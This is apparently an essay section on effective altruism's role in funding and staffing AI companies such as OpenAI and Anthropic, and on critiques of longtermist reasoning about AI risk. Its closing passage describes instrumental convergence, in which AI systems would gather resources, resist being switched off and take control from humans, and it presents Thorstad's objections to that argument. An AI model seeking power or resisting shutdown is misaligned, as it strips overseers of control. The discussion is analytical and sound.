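In early 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine others who joined them. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says seven left to start the company, probably because it counts only founders. It attributes the split to "differences in views on safety" but doesn't specify them.

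Anthropic's founders knew a great deal about making AI more capable. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase. Anthropic (2021) listed that work when it announced its first funding round on 28 May 2021. The round raised $124 million, about four times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, an earlier investor in DeepMind, led the round. Other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder later renamed Polaris Ventures.

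In April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of FTX. His close colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic had about 40 employees, so the round came to about $14.5 million per employee.

Unlike Open Philanthropy in 2017, these backers bought shares, which became very valuable after 2025. They also knew they were paying for more than safety research. In the first announcement, Dario Amodei said Anthropic wanted to make advances that would produce "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. The company planned to spend the second round on large-scale experiments, which it said it needed to study the safety of large models.

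The announcements do not break down the $704 million by investor, so they do not show what share came from effective altruists. Schmidt's investment suggests that Anthropic could have raised some money outside the movement. Replacing the lead investor in a $580 million round for a company of 40 people would probably have been harder.

Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company" in both announcements and did not mention effective altruism, which is consistent with Scribner's report that neither Amodei has ever identified as an effective altruist. But their practical ties to the movement were much closer than their description of themselves suggests. They had links to Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy, and three of the movement's richest donors or sympathisers were investors. The Amodeis may reject the label because they disagree with the movement, dislike its reputation, or never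 thought of themselves as members.

### Advice on working for the companies

The movement's career advisers have been more hesitant than its investors. 80,000 Hours published its guide to working at frontier companies in June 2023 and revised it substantially in August 2024. The guide's recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, governance and information security are among the best available for reducing the risk of catastrophe. It advises against most others, including sales, fundraising and building more powerful models, unless applicants trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them.

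The main reason for caution is that, according to 80,000 Hours, the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies bring transformative AI closer and leave less time to make it safe. Even safety work can do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to favor the kinds of answers people rate highly, makes models easier to control but also more useful, so it has arguably sped up the whole field.

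The guide rejects some applicants' argument that if they turned down a harmful job, somebody else would do it just as well. A company usually expects the person it chooses to do the job better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that good candidates are scarce. The same point weakens a common defence of the movement, that the companies would have hired equally able people without it.

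Critics wanted firmer advice. In July 2024 a forum post, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, accused OpenAI of manipulation, recklessness and neglect of safety. The job board's manager agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative but kept a few of its security and safety jobs, arguing that a listing was not an endorsement. The following month's revision of the guide noted that senior safety staff had resigned, reportedly without ever receiving the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that it had publicly promised for their work, and that departing employees had faced financial pressure not to criticise the company.

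A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a post about the 80,000 Hours YouTube channel, argued that the organisation's advice had given idealistic people "a green light to go for the companies" when they might otherwise have put up with academic pay and insecurity. The commenter thought this had helped to weaken universities as independent critics of the companies and as advisers to governments.

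In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Since a change of strategy in 2025, about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI. That category includes work in governments and nonprofits, so the figure does not show how many people the board sends to AI companies. The 2023 guide cannot have influenced anyone who joined OpenAI or Anthropic before it appeared.

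### Should careful people build it?

Altman's first email, the grant page, the Charter and the career guide all use parts of the same argument for having careful people at the frontier. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever careful people do.
2. Whoever leads the field will have a large say in how AGI turns out.
3. The most useful safety research requires access to the most capable models.
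4. Careful people will stay careful when they have competitors and investors.
5. Their arrival will not speed up the race by enough to cancel the benefits.

The conclusion is that careful people should build AI at the frontier. OpenAI and its funders usually stated only the first three premises, but the conclusion does not follow without the other two.

People who want a pause reject the claim that AGI is coming anyway, at least on the present schedule. Altman gave no argument for the claim in his email. Gleiberman was objecting to the same claim in complaining that "safe AI" left no room to ask whether anyone should build it. Believing the claim can also help make it true, because it gives people a reason to start AI companies.

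There is some evidence that leading companies influence the others. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of tying safety measures to its models' capabilities, and 80,000 Hours credits that policy with prompting similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But 80,000 Hours also expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike. If that happens, it would matter less which company led.

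OpenAI reported that its most valuable safety work had come from working with its most capable systems, and researchers inside a company have stronger models and more computing power. But the career guide also lists independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research, so some of this work can be done outside a company. The commenter who regretted the loss of independent academics would presumably add that a company's employees are badly placed to criticise it.

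According to the post about the job board, OpenAI's leaders did not stay careful. Williams raises the same doubt about the movement, charging that effective altruism has become too tied to the industry to stop it. 80,000 Hours warns of the danger to individuals, whose colleagues can change their views for bad reasons and whose high pay makes it hard to leave.

Timnit Gebru disputes the last premise, accusing the movement of creating the race it claims to make safer. Suppose that without a careful newcomer, the winner would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning and would cut that risk to 10% if it won. Its entry lowers the overall risk to 17.5%, as long as nobody else changes their behaviour. But if the extra competition adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk from every company, including the newcomer, its entry raises the overall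 risk. The documents from these years contain no estimate of either effect.

The argument also includes no test of who is careful, so the founders of each new company can use it against the previous one. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. The Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI after disagreeing about safety and built a competitor. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI because he distrusted DeepMind, started another rival, xAI, in March 2023.

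## 2021 to 2024: AI ethics researchers accuse the movement of driving a race

Timnit Gebru, who studies bias in algorithms, blamed effective altruism for the same series of companies, each founded by people who distrusted the last one. In 2021 she and several co-authors published a paper on the dangers of large language models. She had already left Google in a dispute over it. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to study AI outside the big technology companies.

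### The essay in *Wired*

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its Future Fund, which had paid for longtermist projects, dissolved soon afterwards.

Gebru's essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*, came out in *Wired* within weeks. She wrote that the fraud was getting plenty of attention, but few people had noticed that the movement's ideology was driving the research agenda in AI. The result, she said, was a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'" One of her examples was a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which advertised $100,000 in best-paper prizes and listed the Future Fund as a sponsor. She argued that researchers follow money, so a few billionaires with a shared ideology can turn a field towards their idea of the future.

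She gave a longer history in a 2023 public conversation with Émile Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She said effective altruists had long held that even a tiny chance of extinction by AI outweighs everything else, because so many people might live in the future. In her account, billionaires who shared such ideas funded companies that set out to build AGI. Whenever they lost control of one of those companies, she said, they panicked and started another: OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind, then Anthropic when some of OpenAI's staff became unhappy with it.

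The companies took artists' work without permission and hired workers in Kenya to filter ChatGPT's worst output. One worker said that five months of the work had affected him so badly that he lost his family. Because the companies were supposedly saving humanity, complaints about any of this sounded petty.

Much of the history is accurate, but the evidence that effective altruism's reasoning started the race is weaker. OpenAI's founders worried that Google, their rival, might well succeed, and they didn't need tiny probabilities or a philosophy of the far future to want to beat it. Anthropic supports Gebru's argument better, since donors close to the movement were among its first investors.

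Gebru also sees the same cycle in the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. That is a fair description of Musk, who signed the letter in the month he started xAI, but it is less fair to the more than 30,000 other signatories, very few of whom had an AI company to promote.

The movement was not setting the agenda for academic research as a whole when Gebru wrote. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers made up 0.5% of the total in 2020, or about 35 papers, and 6.4% in 2025. Gebru could reply that the companies with the most computing power, which were her main examples, matter more than the conferences do.

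### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the view. While writing a paper with Gebru about who shaped the AI industry, Torres found that describing each person took a long list of labels. Bostrom's included transhumanism, Extropianism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru combined the labels into the acronym TESCREAL.

| Ideology | Main idea, as Torres or its adherents describe it |
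|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI will start improving itself and quickly leave human intelligence far behind |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humanity's successors should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better |
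| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres published the paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the wish to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI.

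*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises how Gebru and Torres trace AGI back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and people they called unfit to have fewer, a method that takes many generations to work. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because eugenicists developed it early in the twentieth century by asking why anyone should stop at the best possible human. In their account, AGI is a further step, a superior being that is no longer human. Gebru said the link became plain to her when she read Ben Goertzel, a modern cosmist who popularised the term AGI and hoped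 to create what he called transhuman AGI.

A shared origin proves little about whether an idea is true or a project is harmful. Galton also devised correlation, a statistical tool that researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. Bristow and colleagues report that people inside and outside AI safety make a version of this argument, saying that preventing an AI catastrophe is worth doing whatever else the people who first thought of it believed. The doctors who eradicated smallpox said they wanted to do the most good possible, just as Gebru remarked that eugenicists did.

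In addition to their argument from ancestry, Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by leading figures, point to approving citations of Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence, and note how much the community talks about IQ. Torres said that once the two of them began looking for such attitudes, they "pop up everywhere". These examples are evidence about the people quoted. They cannot show how common the attitudes are, because anyone who searches decades of online argument for ugly remarks will find some, and they cannot show whether the attitudes led anybody to build AI.

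Brennan objects to the grouping in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks that delay will lead to deaths. Brennan concedes that they share assumptions outsiders may find strange, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections while disagreeing about nearly everything voters argue over. Brennan argues that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared premises, as if anyone who accepts one item in the acronym accepts the rest, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

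Brennan also thinks Torres takes thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Moral philosophers invent such cases all the time to test their principles, and nobody will ever face this one. Nor, according to Brennan, do people reorganise their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI. Those who work on the problem generally expect advanced AI well before 2100. That contradicts the reasoning Gebru says she heard at second hand from an effective altruism conference more than a decade ago, though she may have heard it accurately, since some people did talk that way. (The objections to longtermism as philosophy are a separate matter.)

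Gebru and Torres answer the point about opponents by calling utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", because in both stories AGI is the most important event in history and a small, clever group has the job of managing it. They have a point, since Musk and Altman admired Bostrom's warnings and then founded a company to build what he had warned about. Fear of AI can therefore lead people to speed it up. But that is a claim about effects, and a list of who shares which beliefs does not establish it.

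The acronym is a poor guide to people's views on how fast to build AI. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky on speed than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who build AGI hold none of these views, but they maintain that the ideologies still drive the race. It is hard to know what evidence would count against that claim. Gebru said that Microsoft had in effect bought OpenAI, and Microsoft had little need of cosmism to see a commercial opportunity.

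### Systems nobody can fully test

Gebru and Torres's best argument in the *First Monday* paper is that trying to build AGI is unsafe in itself, because engineers can only test a system properly if they know what it is for. The argument has little to do with eugenics. A hospital that buys a program for finding tumours in chest X-rays can try it on X-rays from its own patients, measure how often it misses a tumour, and forbid its use on children if nobody has tested it on them. A system meant to do anything, which Gebru and Torres call "unscoped", has no defined set of uses, so testers cannot say when they have finished or which uses should be off limits.

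According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres add that size makes the problem worse. All-purpose models need such large datasets that their builders are less likely to document or understand what is in them, and training the models uses a great deal of energy. They say the resulting harm falls mostly on people who are already badly off, and that describing these models as if they were human lets companies avoid blame for what they do. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems for particular jobs instead.

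The premise about testing has support within the field they criticise. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, because the situations it might meet are effectively unlimited. But Navaie draws a milder conclusion. Clinical trials cannot cover every patient either, yet they still improve medicine, so Navaie proposes stricter standards of evidence for safety claims, including independent checks.

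Whether partial testing is enough depends on how bad an untested failure could be. It is enough for a chatbot that might give a wrong recipe. People who think AI could cause human extinction should find Gebru and Torres's argument more troubling than most readers do, because a single missed failure could cause that extinction. The argument also weakens the case for having careful companies at the frontier. If thorough testing is impossible, a careful company may still catch faults that a careless one would miss, but its advantage is smaller than its founders hoped.

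Researchers can reject AGI as a goal without accepting this account of its origins. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres among those who question the motives behind AGI, but its own objection is that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so the term has caused controversy instead of providing the shared aim it was meant to provide.

### AI safety as a community

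In a less accusatory study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They examined four areas of the community's work: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

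Ahmed and colleagues' main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate it with an imaginary student who wants to use computer science for good. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. That career is a job building large language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads papers on making such models safe, which members have posted on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues say the story is close to a path that people really take, though they don't say how many. If so, it is an example of the reinforcement they describe, because the wish to make AI safe has supplied a company with another engineer.

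Money from the Future Fund sped up the process. In 2022 the fund paid for organisations, research, media projects and individuals, and many of these grants enlarged the community or spread its ideas to outsiders. Within a year, politicians on both sides of the Atlantic were asking community members for advice. The community continued after the fund dissolved, which suggests that it had never depended on Bankman-Fried alone.

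Navaie describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its warnings about a close-knit group that has its own jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and influences policy more than its size would suggest. The danger is that such a group becomes a monoculture. If ten people forecast AGI by 2030 and all got the date from the same report, an official who hears from all of them will mistake one forecast for agreement among ten experts.

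A study like this cannot show that the community is wrong about AI, because a tight group can be right. The student's fears are no less justified because friends share them. Without a similar study of another field, nobody can say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Economists have jargon, prizes and reputations too, and so do AI ethics researchers, whom Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out to describe one community in depth. Ahmed and colleagues also did not try to measure whether the community made AI arrive sooner.

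Newer work gives some of these worries a little more support. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person read it, but the result would be unlikely if more than about 28% of such papers had that kind of support. Nine of the ten openly discussed their own limitations, which one would not expect of a sect. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements.

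Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's bad habits but perhaps gave up some of its strengths.

### The distraction charge

Gebru also objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. She recalls that when CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns, he treated them as minuscule compared with his own. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing humans were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that the other issues will stop mattering once everyone is extinct.

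Gebru argues that the movement dismisses present harms in this way while helping to cause them through its role in the companies responsible. She adds that this suits rich donors, because an employer facing a racial discrimination case, as Musk was, can tell himself that people in the far future need him more than his factory workers do.

Statements like Hinton's rank one danger above another, but they do not show that hearing about the first makes people care less about the second. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk,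 while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Participants then said how much various risks concerned them.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did. The charge that such warnings distract from immediate harms therefore looks wrong as a claim about what ordinary readers feel after seeing alarming news.

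Gebru and her allies mostly complain about money, jobs and access to government, and reading headlines in a survey is a poor model of any of those. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for a hearing on AI has to choose its witnesses, and a foundation that gives $10 million to one institute cannot give the same money to another. The experiments did not examine budgets, lawmakers' attention or the effect of hearing about extinction for years. Bristow and colleagues report that the AI safety side disputes whether it has the larger share of resources.

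Silva and Oduro come closest to measuring this in research. They found that safety papers overtook ethics papers between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Building on Gebru and Torres, Silva and Oduro attribute the neglect of anti-Black harm to the field's intellectual roots. They also cite Ahmed and colleagues to argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

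Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as those about harm to people and groups, so a paper on a racist hiring program would count as ethics almost automatically. This makes the contrast between 11% and 78% less striking than it looks. Safety research could also have overtaken ethics research without displacing it, by growing on new money while ethics research went on as before. To show displacement, someone would have to find grants or posts that moved from ethics to safety.

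Work on present harms need not compete with work on future ones, and some measures would help with both. A law requiring companies to let outsiders test a model before release could reveal both racial bias and an ability to hack. Bristow and colleagues note that both communities fear design flaws that will be hard to reverse. They also think the usual labels are misleading, because discrimination will not go away in the "near term" and loss of control over AI could do serious harm within ten years.

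The companies' safety frameworks, which say what dangers would make them hold back a model, are stronger evidence for Gebru's side. Silva and Oduro find that these documents concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so a model that consistently disadvantaged Black applicants for housing would trigger no response under them. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's framework, which requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

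## 2021 to 2026: objections to the reasoning about transformative AI, and the answers

Other critics attack the reasoning that puts AI first, whoever acts on it. In its longtermist form, the argument has six steps:

1. A vast number of people could live in the future.
2. Their lives matter as much as the lives of people today, and the world is worse if they never exist.
3. Human extinction would prevent all of those lives.
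4. So even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction has more expected value than almost anything that helps only people now alive.
5. AI is probably the likeliest cause of extinction this century, and work done now can reduce the danger.
6. So reducing the risk from AI should be a top priority.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use deliberately cautious numbers for the first step. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they assume only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now. If ten billion people lived in each of those ten million centuries, there would be 10¹⁷ lives. A 0.1% chance of that gives an expected 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, future people, not counting space settlement or digital minds.

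The blog post *Against longtermism* quotes a longtermist example about AI. Suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people are still to come. The grants would then save 10¹⁵ × 0.00001 = 10 billion lives in expectation, or ten lives for every dollar. A donor who gave $10,000 would save 100,000 lives in expectation.

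The argument does not determine how fast AI should be developed. Someone who accepts all six steps could fund a careful laboratory or a campaign to shut laboratories down. Refuting the argument therefore may not settle the dispute over speed.

### Counting only people now alive

Many members say they can drop the first two steps. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, it causes 80 million deaths in expectation, about as many as the Second World War did. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify more government spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

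A large expected death toll does not make AI the best use of a donation unless the donation can reduce that toll. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the movement's forum, gives a break-even cost of $234 billion for cutting existential risk by one percentage point, or about $3,000 per present life saved. Below that cost, the reduction would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do.

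By that standard, $1 billion has to lower the risk by at least 0.004 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that it would lower the risk by 0.001 points. Their grant would save 80,000 people now alive at $12,500 each, about four times what GiveWell's charities spend to save a life. If a quadrillion future people are counted as well, the same grant would save about 30,000 times as many lives per dollar as those charities.

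Greaves and MacAskill meant their figure only as an illustration. A donor who thinks good grants do five times better can ignore future people. But the claim that present people are enough depends on that judgement, and the title of the forum post suggests some doubt about it.

Counting only the living also strengthens the case for speed, as Bostrom noted in 2003. In his 2026 paper on timing, he points out that 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may help, but the patient could die first.

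His 97% threshold assumes that superintelligence would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the increase were only to 60 years, his formula would still make any risk of universal death below 1 − 40/60, or one in three, acceptable. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best date comes later if people care less about distant years of their lives, or if living far beyond 70 adds little value.

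Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead dangerously when it ended. He says that his models do not imply any particular policy, and he told readers of the forum version that, all things considered, he would not endorse the present-people view.

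In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that Bostrom's model captures what people want. He thinks most people would probably refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about their descendants, whom the model leaves out.

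Critics who persuade longtermists to stop counting future people may therefore weaken the best-known argument for waiting.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous number can justify almost anything. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, quotes Bostrom's 2013 calculation that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. This implies about 10⁴⁰ future lives. With numbers that large, any project that could conceivably help humanity survive outranks famine relief, and the donor never has to show that the project is likely to help.

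Shulman and Thornley, who want more spending on preventing catastrophes, agree that the longtermist argument "overshoots" and think a democracy cannot use it to guide policy. Governments that followed it would impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk. Some longtermists disagree, and say that the permanent end of humanity is especially bad on many moral views, for instance because it would waste what past generations built.

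The usual reply is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. It also cites estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Dario Amodei (10–25%).

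These estimates answer only half of the objection, because the chance of a disaster may be large while the chance that any one donor prevents it is minute. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome, so a $10,000 gift has a one in ten billion chance. Defenders can compare this to voting, where one ballot almost never decides an election but millions together do. The comparison is fair as long as the joint effort has a reasonable chance of success.

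The version of the argument that counts only people alive today mostly avoids this problem because at most about 8 billion lives are at stake. A one-in-ten-billion chance of saving them all is worth less than one life in expectation, and speculation about future people in distant galaxies can't raise that value.

This objection is mainly about ethics, but anyone who refuses to decide moral questions by appeal to huge numbers also has to give up the argument for patience in "Astronomical Waste".

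### Numbers without evidence

A second complaint about the arithmetic is that nobody knows the probabilities. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accuse longtermists of false precision. A coin's odds can be learned by tossing it many times, but the invention of AGI can't be rerun. Researchers instead poll experts, whose personal judgements then go into the same formula as if they were measurements.

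The present-people version has this weakness too. If the risk is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, expected deaths are somewhere between 800,000 and 800 million. At the lower end, spending the same money on malaria nets would probably save more lives.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that calculation favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. They describe a longer route to disaster in which human rights abuses weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world cannot deal with a threat to its survival. They find this about as plausible as misaligned AI and think longtermists give it far less attention. They concede that nobody has yet done the research needed to show such a bias.

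A defender can answer that officials often have to act without good data on how frequently something happens. Governments in 1950 had no sample of nuclear wars to estimate from, but they still had to decide how many warheads to build and how to guard them. An official who refuses to estimate the risk from a new model and lets a company release it has in practice judged the risk acceptable. The objection does rule out quoting a single figure without its range. That applies to both sides of the dispute over speed, because Bostrom's optimal delays depend on guesses about how risky AI is and how quickly research would make it safer.

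### Injustice and the view from nowhere

Alice Crary rejects this reasoning altogether. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she traces it to utilitarians' habit of judging wellbeing from a detached "point of view of the universe", which seems to let them add up gains and losses across countries, species and centuries. She thinks this viewpoint hides injustice, because people can recognise many wrongs only if they know the history behind them.

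Suppose a data centre pollutes the air of a poor district. Someone calculating the harm could count the asthma cases, but would probably miss that the city spent decades keeping the district's residents out of better neighbourhoods, which is why the land was cheap and nobody listened to their complaints. Crary thinks that history is part of the wrong, and that people who ignore it will choose poor remedies.

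Some effective altruists reply that nothing in principle stops them from evaluating social movements or borrowing methods from sociology. Crary answers that they would still rank everything by a detached standard of "most good", and so would again ignore the history. This goes too far, because history can inform a calculation, as it does when governments decide how much to pay in reparations for past injustice. She is more convincing about what longtermists have actually done.

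Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and Toby Ord rank it below AI in their books because it is less likely to cause extinction, although it is already killing people and driving them from their homes. She also cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's Future Fund. He suggested in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, since rich countries innovate more. He has since added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable, and said that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

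Peter Singer, whose argument about poverty inspired many effective altruists, also doubts that humanity is at a uniquely important moment. If it is, he says, helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely to improve the future as anything else, and if it isn't, the help will have done good anyway. Crary welcomes his doubts but not his remedy, because she thinks the older, poverty-focused effective altruism overlooked unjust institutions just as much.

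The present-people version answers only part of her argument. It gives equal weight to a death from heat and a death from AI, so climate change no longer ranks lower on the grounds that some people would survive it. This version still leaves out who caused the harm and what they owe.

In her April 2026 talk, Crary said that longtermism presents AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project, and so makes the harm that AI companies do along the way look minor. She quoted Elon Musk's remark that his businesses "are philanthropy."

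Her objection is relevant to speed here, because a company that has to settle with artists, workers and neighbours first will build more slowly than one that treats their complaints as a distraction. But the conclusion of the six-step argument is that AI should be made less dangerous. To justify building AGI on that basis, a company also has to believe that building it will lower the risk or bring benefits that outweigh it. Musk's remark shows that a businessman found the language of philanthropy useful, but not that he would have built less without it.

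### Accountability and inevitability

Loi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from law and politics. They argue that a policy against human extinction only appears neutral, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Rights and dignity do not fit into the calculations behind such a policy, so they are tacitly given less weight.

They think the illusion is convenient for companies. A company that supports research on superintelligence risks no money over the danger it describes, since AI will either remain controllable and profitable or end the world, in which case profits won't matter. Rules on discrimination, working conditions or energy use would cost the company money now. This is a good objection to research grants but a weaker one to a pause in development, which would stop companies from selling better models.

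The paper's most relevant argument about speed is its attack on technological determinism, the belief that technology advances whatever people decide. Loi and colleagues complain, much as Gleiberman did, that people who assume AGI is coming ask only how to make it safe, and not which systems to build, who should build them and under what limits. A society that sees the pace of AI as its own choice can slow it down instead of only preparing for AGI as if it were inevitable.

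The critics' chief example is MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which says that current trends in AI would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to continue as usual. That is a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes, and it doesn't rule out intervention.

Loi and colleagues also quote MacAskill and Moorhouse on the "tempting plan" of making superintelligence safe and leaving other problems for it to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this plan as an objection to their own view, which is that people need to prepare now for several other challenges, including AI-enabled dictatorship and new weapons. They do accept that the plan makes sense in many cases. The complaint that MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out environmental damage is fairer.

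Kessler objects to longtermism's view of history. People who believed in progress, he says, saw the past as evidence that things get better and the present as one more step. Historians have described a newer mood, presentism, in which people expect catastrophe and can imagine only more of the present. Longtermism fits neither view, because it treats the present as a brief, dangerous moment that decides everything, and the future as so large that the past hardly matters.

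Kessler applies Bostrom's 2002 description of past disasters as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" to the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade. His remedy comes from the German philosopher Walter Benjamin, who wanted historians to recover what triumphant stories leave out. Kessler suggests, among other things, studying the Codrington Plantation in Barbados, where enslaved people's labour helped to enrich All Souls College, part of the University of Oxford, where longtermists later calculated the value of the future.

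Kessler identifies a real change of emphasis, but he relies on a few authors and their wealthy admirers, and he offers no evidence that reading those authors changed how anyone else thinks about the past. His objection is almost entirely about ethics, so a person could accept all of it and still want AI to arrive quickly, slowly or never.

### Would AI seek power?

The fifth step of the argument, that AI is the most likely cause of extinction, often relies on a theory called instrumental convergence, which holds that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system whose goal is to cure cancer, win at chess or make paper clips would be more likely to succeed if it had more money and computers and nobody could switch it off. So systems with very different goals might all try to take control from humans.

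Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this moves too quickly between three claims:

- Power would help many AI systems to achieve their goals.
- Many AI systems will seek power.
- Many AI systems will seek so much power that, if they succeed, humanity loses control for ever.

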